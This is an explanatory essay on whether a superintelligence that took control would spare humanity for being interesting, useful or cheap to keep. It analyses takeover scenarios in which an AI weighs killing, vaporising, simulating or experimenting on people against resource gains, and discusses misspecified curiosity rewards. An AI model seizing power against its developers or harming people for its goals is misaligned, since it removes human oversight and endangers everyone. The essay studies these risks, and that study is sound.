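# Would a superintelligence spare humanity because people are interesting, useful or cheap to keep?

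## Three reasons a powerful AI might leave people alone

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence take seriously the possibility that machines will one day far surpass people in ability and take control of the world. A machine that did so could still leave people alive, and scientists, novelists and heads of companies have suggested reasons why it would. Three reasons are especially common. The first is that people are interesting, so a machine would keep them to study. The second is that people are useful, either for their work or for something else that only they can supply. The third is that people are cheap to keep, because Earth has a tiny share of the resources in space and a machine would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone.

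The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose neural-network methods went into smartphone speech software, touched on all three reasons in an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He expected AIs to be intensely curious about people for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. Later they would turn to other AIs and emigrate to space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He gave little weight to usefulness. He called the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, the stupidest ever, since a brain produces about thirty watts and keeping its owner alive takes much more. Even on this optimistic account, AIs lose interest in people once they understand them, and people's safety then depends on the AIs having better places to be. Schmidhuber pointed out that there are still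 lots of frogs, although people are much smarter, but conceded in the same answer that people have wiped out many species by accident.

These reasons are appealing because they don't require the AI to be good or to care about anyone. Nobody has a reliable way to make an AI care about people. If any sufficiently intelligent AI would keep people alive for its own reasons, humanity could fail to find one and still survive. But such reasons can lapse. A scientist ends a study when the results are in, and a workshop throws out a tool when a better one arrives. Keeping people because they are cheap to keep could also end if the AI found a better use for the resources, whereas someone who loves an old dog feeds it without asking what else the money could buy.

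### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any person or institution at almost every task. An ordinary laptop can now run chess programs that no grandmaster can beat, and a superintelligence would have that sort of lead in engineering, persuasion and running companies as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a very similar definition, and *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) takes Bostrom's definition as its starting point.

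An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain effectively all power, against the intentions of their developers. Whether a superintelligence would spare humanity is mostly a question about what happens after a takeover. Before one, people can still bargain, resist or switch AI systems off, and an AI may treat them well for that reason alone. Sparing humanity means leaving people alive, whatever happens to their freedom, numbers or surroundings.

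A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with its other goals. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and buying the ticket is an instrumental one. If her sister moves in next door, the woman no longer has a reason to buy the ticket. Keeping people for their labour would be an instrumental goal, like buying the ticket. Interest in people could be either kind, since a machine might study them to learn something it needs or because it wants the knowledge for its own sake.

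Indifference means giving no weight to whether people live. Most drivers are indifferent to the insects that hit the windscreen. They don't want to kill them, but they wouldn't take a longer road to spare them. Slight care means giving people's survival or wishes a tiny positive weight. A driver who cares slightly about hedgehogs would brake for one but wouldn't give up driving to protect them.

### Neither hate nor love

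Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote the best-known statement of what an AI's indifference could mean. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, adding that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else.

The remark was published in 2008 in Yudkowsky's chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had announced a draft of the chapter on 4 June 2006 in an email headed *Two draft papers* (2006), and the sentence appears in the draft (2006) dated 31 August that year. In the chapter, the remark follows a scenario in which an AI acquires molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky argued that this would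 be fatal for people unless the AI specifically considered the effects on living things when choosing the rearrangement. The journalist Tom Chivers later used the remark's opening words as the title of a book about Yudkowsky's circle. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Aaronson called the book a triumph.

Bostrom had made much the same point seven years before the draft. On a mailing list in March 1999, Billy Brown doubted that a superintelligence would care about its supply of atoms, since it would soon move on to more exotic technology. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that if the machine is better off with people's atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could be dead, unless its makers had been wise enough to ensure it was ethical. On his argument, even a small gain would be enough, because a machine that gives no weight to people would have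 no reason to forgo it.

### What an AI would weigh

The whole dispute fits into one comparison. After a takeover, an AI keeps people if

interest + usefulness + care + outside payment > resources + delay + risk.

Each term measures how far keeping people advances the AI's final goals or sets them back. Interest is the value of what the AI learns from people or gets from watching them. Usefulness is the value of their work and of anything they trade. Care is the weight the AI gives to people for their own sake, which is zero for an indifferent AI and negative for one that dislikes people. Outside payment is whatever a third party, such as an alien civilisation, would give the AI for keeping people alive.

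On the other side, resources are the matter and energy people take up, delay is the growth the AI gives up to keep Earth habitable, and risk is the trouble people might cause. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, argued for the resource and risk terms in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He said that the biosphere holds a good deal of energy, and that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised delay in a reply to Soares and thought it mattered far more than the energy in living things.

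The resource term is an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the resources the AI uses to keep people. If a landlord renews a tenant's lease at 1,000 a month when a café has offered 3,000 for the same rooms, the landlord gives up 2,000 a month, so the tenant may have to leave despite being worth something to the landlord. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky applied the idea to an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Caplan (2016) quotes him as saying that leaving a person alive "represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips". Caplan doubted most of Yudkowsky's wider case, including the idea that AI could leap ahead quickly, but accepted this step without argument.

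In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that being useful would protect people only if they were better than the alternatives. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* accepts that people are useful for many things but argues that almost all of them could be done better another way. An AI that wanted a variety of opinions could design a range of AI minds that were more varied than people and took fewer resources to run. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* compares people to horses after the car arrived. The number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, although horses could still do some farm work. The remaining horses were kept because they were still useful for something or because people liked them.

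A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and each option is scored in points worth a fixed number of digits. The AI can keep everyone, keep a twentieth of humanity on a small reserve, or keep nobody, which scores zero.

| | Everyone stays | Small reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 15 | 12 |
| Usefulness | 40 | 2 |
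| Care | 0 | 0 |
| Outside payment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for keeping** | **55** | **14** |
| Resources | 100 | 5 |
| Delay | 5 | 1 |
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| **Total against** | **115** | **8** |

With the resources people now use, the AI could build and power computers worth 120 points. Subtracting 20 for the trouble of clearing the ground leaves the 100 points for resources. People contribute 55 points, yet keeping all of them leaves the AI 60 points worse off than keeping none. Keeping everyone would be the better of those two options only if their work were worth more than 100 points instead of 40. The reserve comes out 6 points ahead, because a small population is nearly as informative as a large one and takes much less to keep. This AI would spare humanity only in the sense that some people would survive, since nineteen in twenty would die.

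Suppose the same AI cares slightly about people. It commands a trillion points of resources and values the survival of everyone alive at a billionth of that, or 1,000 points, which outweighs everything else in the table. Keeping everyone now scores 1,055 against 115, a gain of 940. Whether the AI keeps everyone depends on what it cares about. If it cares about each person equally, the reserve gets only a twentieth of the 1,000 points, for a gain of 56, and the AI keeps everyone. If it cares about the survival of the species, the reserve gets the full 1,000 points, for a gain of 1,006, and the AI keeps only the reserve.

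Being cheap to keep adds nothing in people's favour. It means only that the terms on the right are small. If people offered the AI no interest, work or payment, and the AI did not care about them, the left-hand side would be zero, and losing even a thousandth of a point by sparing them would tip the decision against them. Cheapness can save people by itself only if the right-hand side is zero or less, because getting at their resources would use up more than the AI gained.

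Many who are persuaded that people would be cheap to keep seem to be comparing Earth with the rest of the universe. One reader of Caplan's post objected that people's atoms could become paperclips, but that harvesting dark matter would yield more. Soares replies to this line of thought that the AI does not have to choose. It can take the energy of both the Sun and the biosphere, so long as the biosphere holds more energy than extracting it would use. That seems right for an AI with machinery to spare. An AI whose machines are all busy elsewhere would have a reason to leave Earth until later, which would benefit the people living there in the meantime, but that reason would last only until the AI had built more machines.

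Christiano accepted that the comparison matters but disputed the sizes of the things being compared. If keeping people takes as few resources as he thinks, then even tiny preferences about people, for or against, will outweigh that use of resources, and the question becomes whether an AI would have any such preferences. Soares had set that subject aside, apart from saying that making an AI care a little is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. So the two disagree more about how likely an AI is to be indifferent than about what an indifferent AI would do.

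### From Minsky to the present

In 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," according to *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine (Darrach, 1970). The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in 1988. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) named extinction as one possible outcome. He also recalled a rule proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. Bostrom's email followed in 1999, Yudkowsky's chapter between 2006 and 2008, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, Caplan's exchange with Yudkowsky in 2016 and Schmidhuber's interview in 2017. *From Turing's Speculations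 to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the wider history of such worries back to Alan Turing.

Since 2022 much of the argument has been on blogs and forums, with Soares and Christiano among the main participants. In 2023 Sparrow objected to life as a pet, however kind the owner. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the supplementary page *Its Favorite Things* lists trade with people and the size of the universe among the hopes the book tries to answer. Elon Musk has lately given two of the three reasons. In October 2026 he named curiosity as a safeguard to build into AI, in a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 published as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In December he called people a proven backup for digital minds, whose reliability nobody has yet tested, according to a report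 on the Chinese site 凤凰网, *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026).

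## The argument that people are too interesting to destroy

The best-known version of this argument comes from Elon Musk, who applies it to the AI his company xAI is building. He introduced xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in a live audio talk on Twitter in July 2023. He wanted an AI that would try to understand the universe, and he thought the safest kind would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023), Fortune's report on the talk, also quotes him as saying that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than people.

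Musk had two reasons for preferring curiosity to a moral code. First, anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Second, he feared that an AI taught to be good could flip into its opposite, which is known as the Waluigi effect. The blogger Scott Alexander examined the plan within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He shared Musk's unease about fixing one culture's values in a machine, but he knew of little evidence for such flips. He added that if they did happen, a curious AI could flip too, and would then prefer boring things like moon dust to interesting things like cities.

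### Musk's reasoning in 2026

In January 2026 Musk said on the Moonshots podcast that an AI that cared about truth, curiosity and beauty would care about people (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He said truth would keep the AI sane. His example of what could go wrong was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and concludes that it must deliver them dead. Curiosity, he said, would lead the AI to foster every form of sentience, because people are more interesting than rocks. He also said a sense of beauty would make the future great, but he did not explain why an AI would include people in its idea of beauty.

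A month later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew out a fuller version, which runs roughly as follows.

1. xAI gives its AI the final goal of understanding the universe.
2. An AI with that goal is curious about everything, and one of the things it wants to find out is what will become of humanity.
3. It can find that out only if people survive and go on developing.
4. Killing them would gain it very little, since their matter would make only a few more robots or solar cells, and the robots would be much like the ones it already had.
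5. So it keeps people alive and watches what they do.

Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but have not helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best that humanity could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would certainly tell it to. He was now relying on the AI to care about people rather than to find them interesting. An AI that cared about human civilisation would have a reason to protect it even if it found people dull.

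Patel also doubted that a love of truth would help. He said physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were rigorous about physics, but that was no reason to want them to gain power. Musk replied that a scientist stuck in such a system does physics inside it. He added that he was talking about probabilities, and that although Grok might not stick to its mission, trying to give it one was better than not trying.

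Musk does not expect people to stay in charge. Patel suggested that this made him "in some sense" a doomer whose best hope was that an AI would keep people around because they were interesting, and Musk said he was just trying to be realistic. In July he told The Economist, in an interview titled *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that people would probably not be in control in ten years, because the gap in intelligence between AI and people would be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees. When the interviewer asked whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots ending humanity, he said that in the long run everyone is dead and that his philosophy now was to enjoy the ride.

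### Banks's Minds and Schmidhuber's scientists

Musk told Patel that the closest thing to a good future was probably the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and artificial worlds, and the people who live there have whatever they want and no need to work. The Culture is a poor illustration of curiosity keeping people alive, because the Minds look after people out of fondness. In *Excession* (1996), they amuse themselves by inventing whole universes with different physical laws, and ordinary reality looks drab to them by comparison. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (TheZvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that such an arrangement would last. He called it fairly dystopian anyway, since nearly everyone in the Culture leads a life that makes no difference to anything and eventually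 chooses to die.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber comes closer to a pure argument from curiosity. According to a description of one of his podcast appearances on VoiceRank, he argued that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and will want to protect life. In a talk to a Spanish audience, he explained this fascination by pointing out that civilisation, from the first farmers to the first AIs, has taken about 13,000 years, roughly a millionth of the history of the universe. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, expected future AI scientists to be "super interested" in how they emerged from that brief period, much as human scientists study where humans came from.

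Schmidhuber also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode that the fascination would end once AIs understood life, which makes his forecast less reassuring than Musk's. The origin of AI is in the past, so once an AI has established it, nothing people do later can add to it. Musk's AI would be curious about where humanity is going, and that question stays open as long as there are people. That curiosity would therefore protect people for longer, as long as the AI still cared about the answer.

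### More interesting than what?

Mowshowitz objected that Musk was comparing people with rocks, a trivial alternative, when an AI that wanted the world to be as interesting as possible would compare keeping people with everything else it could do with the same energy. He also noted that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity has no future.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI could build other minds to study, and that for almost any set of tastes the most fascinating minds would not be human. Alexander's example of an alternative to humans was a race of sentient lizard-people, which might start to sound appealing after a thousand years of studying human flourishing. Yudkowsky had made a related objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. *Taking the AI's Perspective* retells his argument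 that a machine that wanted to find simple explanations could get them much faster from devices built to supply them than from human art and science.

When Patel raised this point, Musk replied that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, but that a few more copies of the same robot would add almost nothing, whereas getting rid of humanity would lose all the information that goes with it. Mowshowitz found this unimpressive, because an AI that wanted variety could make the robots different from each other.

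A superintelligence can create something more interesting than people, but Musk's reply is stronger than that suggests. An AI with the run of the solar system could keep people and put the lizard-people on Mars. By sparing humanity, it would give up only the last project it would have added, using the matter and energy that people take up, and that might be its ten-thousandth new species. If each new species is a little less surprising than the one before, the ten-thousandth could easily be duller than the only human civilisation there is. People should therefore be compared with the least interesting project that the AI would otherwise have carried out, rather than with rocks or the most fascinating mind that anyone could design. Nobody knows what that project would be. It depends on how quickly the AI loses interest in variety, and so on the exact form that its curiosity takes.

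An AI could also learn more from people than from a species it designed itself, just as an engineer learns more from someone else's machine than from one built to her own plans. The artist and researcher Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) makes a version of this argument in an open letter to future AIs. He writes that humanity is an actual case of an advanced species produced by evolution, and so a source of data for an AI that may one day meet others.

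As with the AI that calculates pi, that is a good reason to keep a small reserve of people but a much weaker reason to keep eight billion. Most of them would be more of the same, as Musk says of the extra robots.

### The fruit fly's position

Alexander's main objection was that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. An AI could find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It could also find both interesting, and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and prod them. Shin was reminded of *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a 1967 short story in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever.

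Even a scientist who begins by making the subjects happy tends to move on to other experiments. Alexander wrote that researchers have now and then built colonies of contented, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long a rat will struggle before it drowns.

A defender of Musk could say that some kinds of knowledge can't be gained by interfering with the subject. A zoologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees live has to leave them in the forest, because a chimpanzee in a laboratory will only show her how chimpanzees behave in laboratories. Musk's question about where humanity is going is similar, because an AI that put people in tanks couldn't learn where they would have gone on their own.

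This seems to me too quick a rescue if it is meant to cover everyone.

The AI could leave one continent undisturbed and experiment on the others. An AI that only wanted to observe people without interfering would have no reason to cure diseases, stop wars or provide the age of plenty that Musk has promised, since doing so would spoil its data.

Alexander also doubted that anybody could build such an AI on purpose. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, but many different motives can produce the behaviour they reward. He imagined an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Its real aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could best achieve by emptying the solar system so that there were no atoms left to locate. He preferred an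 AI that followed orders, because Musk could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it began vivisecting people.

### Records and simulations

Even if the AI wants to know about people and would learn most by leaving them alone, it may not need them alive. Alexander himself predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals as an inconvenience and run simulations instead. Many of these would be crude. The citizens in the computer game *SimCity* are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic, which is enough detail for answering questions about traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise suggest that an AI that cared about its history might settle for brains in storage, or for a digital record of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

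Whether simulating people would take less energy than keeping them alive depends on how much detail the AI wants. By Schmidhuber's figure, a brain uses about thirty watts, so eight billion brains use 240 gigawatts, about half of the 500 gigawatts that Musk gave Patel as average electricity use in the United States. That is not much power for a complete working model of humanity, and a simulation faithful enough to show what every living person would do next might well take more. But living people also need farms, houses and heating, which use many times more energy than their brains do, and an AI could learn a good deal from simulating one town.

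A scientist can also run a simulation more than once. With only one real history, an AI could never tell how much of it was luck. In a simulation, it could change the route Franz Ferdinand's driver took in Sarajevo in 1914 and see whether the war still came. But it would have to know that the simulation was accurate, and the obvious way to check is to compare it with real people. An AI that was unsure of its simulation would have a reason to keep some of them, at least until the simulation had matched their behavior for long enough.

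### Keeping the option open

An AI might have a reason to keep people even if it doesn't find them interesting now, because it suspects it could find a use for them later. A landowner who can't decide whether to fell an old oak wood has a similar reason to wait, since she can still fell it next year but would need two hundred years to replace it. Extinction is also hard to reverse, and an AI early in its existence has a great deal left to learn. The extra value of a choice that keeps other choices open is called option value. The argument from option value is probably the best of this kind, because it would apply to an AI with almost any goal.

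James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and a fourth author put the argument first in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter to a future superintelligence. They assume that the AI neither loves nor hates people. If it plans to turn whole planets into computers, they write, it should expect to learn much more than it knows now, so it should value keeping its options open. It might be able to bring people back after killing them, but Miller and his coauthors ask whether it is sure that this would take fewer resources than keeping them alive. If it is determined to go ahead, they beg it at least to make certain first that it knows how to reverse the decision.

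The letter gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an AI would lose 100 points, counting resources, delay and risk, by keeping everyone alive for a century. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that it discovers a use for people worth a million points during that time. Having people available is then worth 1,000 points on average. But the AI would lose only 5 points by keeping a twentieth of humanity in a reserve, which could supply the same use. It could also scan everyone and keep only the records. It would then lose 1 point for storage, and another 10,000 if it needed to recreate people. Since there is only one chance in a thousand that it would, recreation adds 10 points to the average loss.

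| What the AI keeps | Average value | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| A small reserve | 1,000 | 5 | 995 |
| Perfect records only | 1,000 | 11 | 989 |
| Records that lose a fifth of the value | 800 | 11 | 789 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only alternative is to keep nothing, option value saves everyone by a wide margin. Perfect records reverse the result, because they preserve the same option for 11 points instead of 100. In general, an AI does better to keep people than to keep records of them if

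cost of keeping people < cost of storage + chance of a use × (cost of recreating people + value the records lose).

When the records are perfect, the last term is zero, so the possible value of people does not affect the choice. Even if people were worth a trillion points, the AI would still prefer the records, because it could get the trillion either way. People are safer if the records are bad. With these numbers, keeping everyone beats keeping records once the records lose more than about 9 percent of the value. That might happen if what mattered was something the AI had not thought to scan, or a living culture it could not restart from a file. But the small reserve does better than either option, as long as it can supply everything that all of humanity could.

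The option also loses value over time. Suppose the chance of finding a use halves with each century in which the AI finds none. If the AI had to choose between keeping everyone and keeping nobody, it would keep everyone for four centuries and then stop, because in the fifth the option would be worth only about 62 points. If it could keep a reserve but had no records, it would keep the reserve for eight centuries. If it also had perfect records, it would keep the reserve for two centuries and then rely on the records alone.

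One reader of the letter made the same point in the comments, writing in the character of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with squiggles. The AI would probably keep people in some form until it knew that they were no help, since keeping them would take comparatively few resources, but its top priority would be to work out its strategy, and it would not stay uncertain for long. Another reader worried that nothing in the letter would give an AI a motive to make the lives it preserved worth living.

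The argument is strongest, though, while an AI is still developing, and it weakens as the AI gets better at science and at copying people. Alexey Turchin, who wrote an earlier letter called *Message to Any Future AI*, explained that he was addressing a "Young AI", which is above human level but still improving itself and not yet all-powerful. Such an AI would have the most left to learn, and it might not yet be able to scan or rebuild a person, so for a while extinction would be irreversible. Turchin thought it would see that people's atoms were worth extremely little to it, even compared with the small value of preserving people.

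The letter writers expect AI developers to train future systems on text from the internet, and hope that their arguments will reach an AI before it has the power to kill anyone. In his update of the letter by Miller and colleagues, Chakrabarti adds that the AI may want to keep a variety of ways of thinking, in case the human way turns out to complement its own. He asks the AI only to delay destroying humanity, perhaps for hundreds of years.

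## What a machine built to be curious would seek

Musk and most of his critics use the word "curiosity" in its everyday sense, but in machine learning it has an exact meaning. The reward an AI gets in training is a number. Since 1990, researchers have experimented with rewards that are not tied to any outside goal and depend only on what the machine observes and how well it predicts or explains those observations. Different ways of calculating such a reward lead to very different behaviour.

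### Three formulas

The oldest version rewards surprise, or prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, wrote it as

reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action).

Here p is the probability that the machine's model of the world assigned to its next observation, given its current observation and action. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is in bits. The reward is zero for an event the model assigned a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of 1 in 2, and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024.

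Another version rewards information gain, which is the change in the machine's beliefs:

reward = Σ p_new(h) × log₂ [p_new(h) / p_old(h)].

Each h is a hypothesis about how the world works, p_old(h) and p_new(h) are the probabilities the machine gave it before and after the observation, and Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. If a detective thinks four suspects are equally likely to be guilty and a clue clears three of them, the clue gives the detective log₂(1 / 0.25), or 2 bits, of information. A clue that changes none of the probabilities gives 0 bits, even if it is startling.

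Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, preferred a third:

reward = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history).

The history is everything the machine has done and observed so far. Each program is a description from which the machine can reproduce that history, and C is the program's length in bits. The machine earns a reward when it finds a shorter description of that history. Finding Newton's law of gravity would be a large step of this kind, because the law replaces long records of falling objects with a few symbols. Finding a way to calculate the digits of pi would be another. A million of them take about 3.3 million bits to store and pass any simple statistical test for randomness, but a very short program calculates them all.

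### The fair coin

Suppose a machine can flip a fair coin any number of times, but starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely.

If the machine is rewarded for prediction error, it can keep getting reward from a fair coin indefinitely. Its model soon settles on a probability of one half for heads, and each flip then gives 1 bit of reward. The machine will stay with the coin forever unless it finds something even less predictable.

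A machine rewarded for information gain gets 0.28 bits from the first coin flip, about 0.007 from the hundredth and about 0.00007 from the ten-thousandth. It leaves as soon as anything else offers more. A machine rewarded for compression progress has even less reason to stay, because a long run of fair flips has no description much shorter than the run itself.

Schmidhuber made the same point with two boring places. A machine has nothing left to learn in the dark, where it can soon predict everything it sees, or in front of a screen of white noise, where it can never predict anything.

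### The noisy television

A source of endless, pointless surprise is usually called a noisy television. Schmidhuber saw the problem by 1991, but Burda and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration. They first rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and these agents did surprisingly well. One version collected more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, although its reward didn't include points. An agent playing *Super Mario Bros.* found 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict.

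They then built a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal consistently after a very long run. A better model of the world would not have solved this problem. Even a perfect model's average surprise at a random process equals the randomness of that process, so the agent seeks the most random thing it can find.

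An AI with this kind of curiosity would probably prefer people to rocks, as Musk expects, but it would prefer static to people.

Rewarding learning is the obvious fix, but it is harder to do than the coin example suggests. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several rewards on a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which an agent could learn. The other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly each agent predicted the learnable half. Guessing would give an error of about 7.07.

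| What the agent's reward depended on | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| How rarely it had visited a square | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimate of the unavoidable noise | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for improvement over a single step did worse than an agent moving at random, because one step is a very unreliable measure of learning. The best agent needed a second network to estimate the error that training could not remove. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) similarly compares a model's errors with those of its previous version, and tests this approach in a 3D maze and in Atari games.

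Even a perfectly trained agent can fail to explore if it has the wrong reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly. In the main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display stays blank, or skip the answer and play with a display of random digits and colours whose rules it already knows. The paper proves that an agent maximising prediction error always chooses the display, while an agent maximising information gain chooses the answer, provided it values earlier rewards more than later ones.

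Some other rewards for changes in belief can be higher when an agent learns less. Suppose it can learn four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and lose the fourth for good. Information gain is higher for learning all four, but Viteri and colleagues found two similar formulas that give a higher reward for learning three, because several small changes in belief can add up to more than a single large one. An AI built on either formula might draw out its study of people, and so keep them longer, because of an unintended quirk in how it adds up rewards.

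### Curiosity in language models

Developers now use curiosity rewards in training language models, mostly to stop them settling too early on one way of solving a problem. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics and gave it a bonus for answers to which it had assigned a low probability. Its average score on four sets of problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. They capped the bonus so that the model could not gain from answers that were odd but wrong. They also had to withdraw it during training, because keeping it at full strength throughout left the average at 48.2, the same as with no bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) describes a related bonus for lines of reasoning that the model has rarely tried, which also improved results.

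This is a long way from wanting to understand the universe. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, object that such bonuses measure the variety of a model's own output. They argue that a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to it, improve those predictions as it goes, choose actions for what they will teach it, and retain what it learns. For open-ended curiosity, it must also choose its own questions. They found systems that meet the first four conditions but none that fully meets all five, because people still supply the problem or the data.

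Their best examples include WorldLLM, an agent that writes down hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. WorldLLM did best when its reward was plain prediction error. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate, the same problem that one-step improvement had on the grid. Developers under pressure to get results may therefore choose prediction error, even though it rewards an agent for watching random static.

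Shortcuts in checking for new information can also recreate the television problem, where random noise counts as new. The agents in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) lose reward for an action that adds no new information. In practice, the program only checks whether the agent has already seen exactly the same text, so a page of new gibberish would avoid the penalty.

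### How long people would stay interesting

Suppose a developer avoids all these traps and builds an AI that maximises information gain. People are much more complex than a coin, but the same arithmetic applies if what there is to learn about them is fixed.

Take a standard statistical model with k unknown quantities, such as the strengths of k different influences on how people behave. After n observations, the uncertainty about each quantity has shrunk to roughly 1/√n of its starting size. Narrowing one quantity that far takes ½ ln n units of information, where ln is the natural logarithm and each unit, called a nat, is about 1.44 bits. For all k quantities the total is (k/2) ln n, and so the nth observation adds about

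k / (2n).

For the coin, k is 1, so the hundredth flip adds 1/200 of a nat, which is the 0.007 bits given above. A larger k makes a subject more rewarding, but the reward still falls at the same rate. If the AI watches people at a steady pace, it learns as much from year 1 to year 10 as from year 10 to year 100, or from year 100 to year 1,000.

In year t, the AI gains about k/(2t) nats from studying people. If it could gain g nats a year by using the resources people take up for some other study, then after about k/(2g) years it would learn more by switching. If k is a million unknown quantities and g is 5,000 nats a year (both invented numbers), that point comes after about a century.

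The pace of observation cancels out of this calculation, so a large population has no lasting advantage over a small one. The AI would learn more at first from eight billion people than from a reserve of 400 million, but in any later year both groups add the same k/(2t). The reserve takes a twentieth of the resources, so g falls to 250 and the AI has reason to keep the reserve for 2,000 years. The calculation assumes that people are all samples of one pattern. If each person has quirks that the AI can learn only from that person, k grows with the population and a larger population is worth more, though the AI's interest in each person still fades.

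But humanity keeps changing. People found religions, invent instruments and argue about new things, so old observations go out of date. If the coin's bias kept drifting, a machine tracking it would go on learning from every flip, and its reward would level off instead of shrinking towards zero. A changing society could hold an AI's interest in the same way for as long as it kept changing.

But the reply leaves out resource use. The drifting coin supplies endless new information about its bias and takes almost nothing to run. The argument therefore protects people only if living people yield more learning per unit of resource than anything else the AI could study or build. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a similar problem with a television. A reward that protects an agent from a screen flipping between a few preset images could still trap it forever in front of one that showed an infinite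 series of new images.

Compression progress sets a higher standard because the AI has to find real patterns, but mathematics offers an unlimited supply of them to anyone with a computer. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) studied how a machine could predict where it will make such progress. They proved that the chance of another breakthrough on a given body of data falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and confirmed the trend in three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. An AI that followed this rule would give up on people after a long enough period without a breakthrough, even if they were about to do something remarkable.

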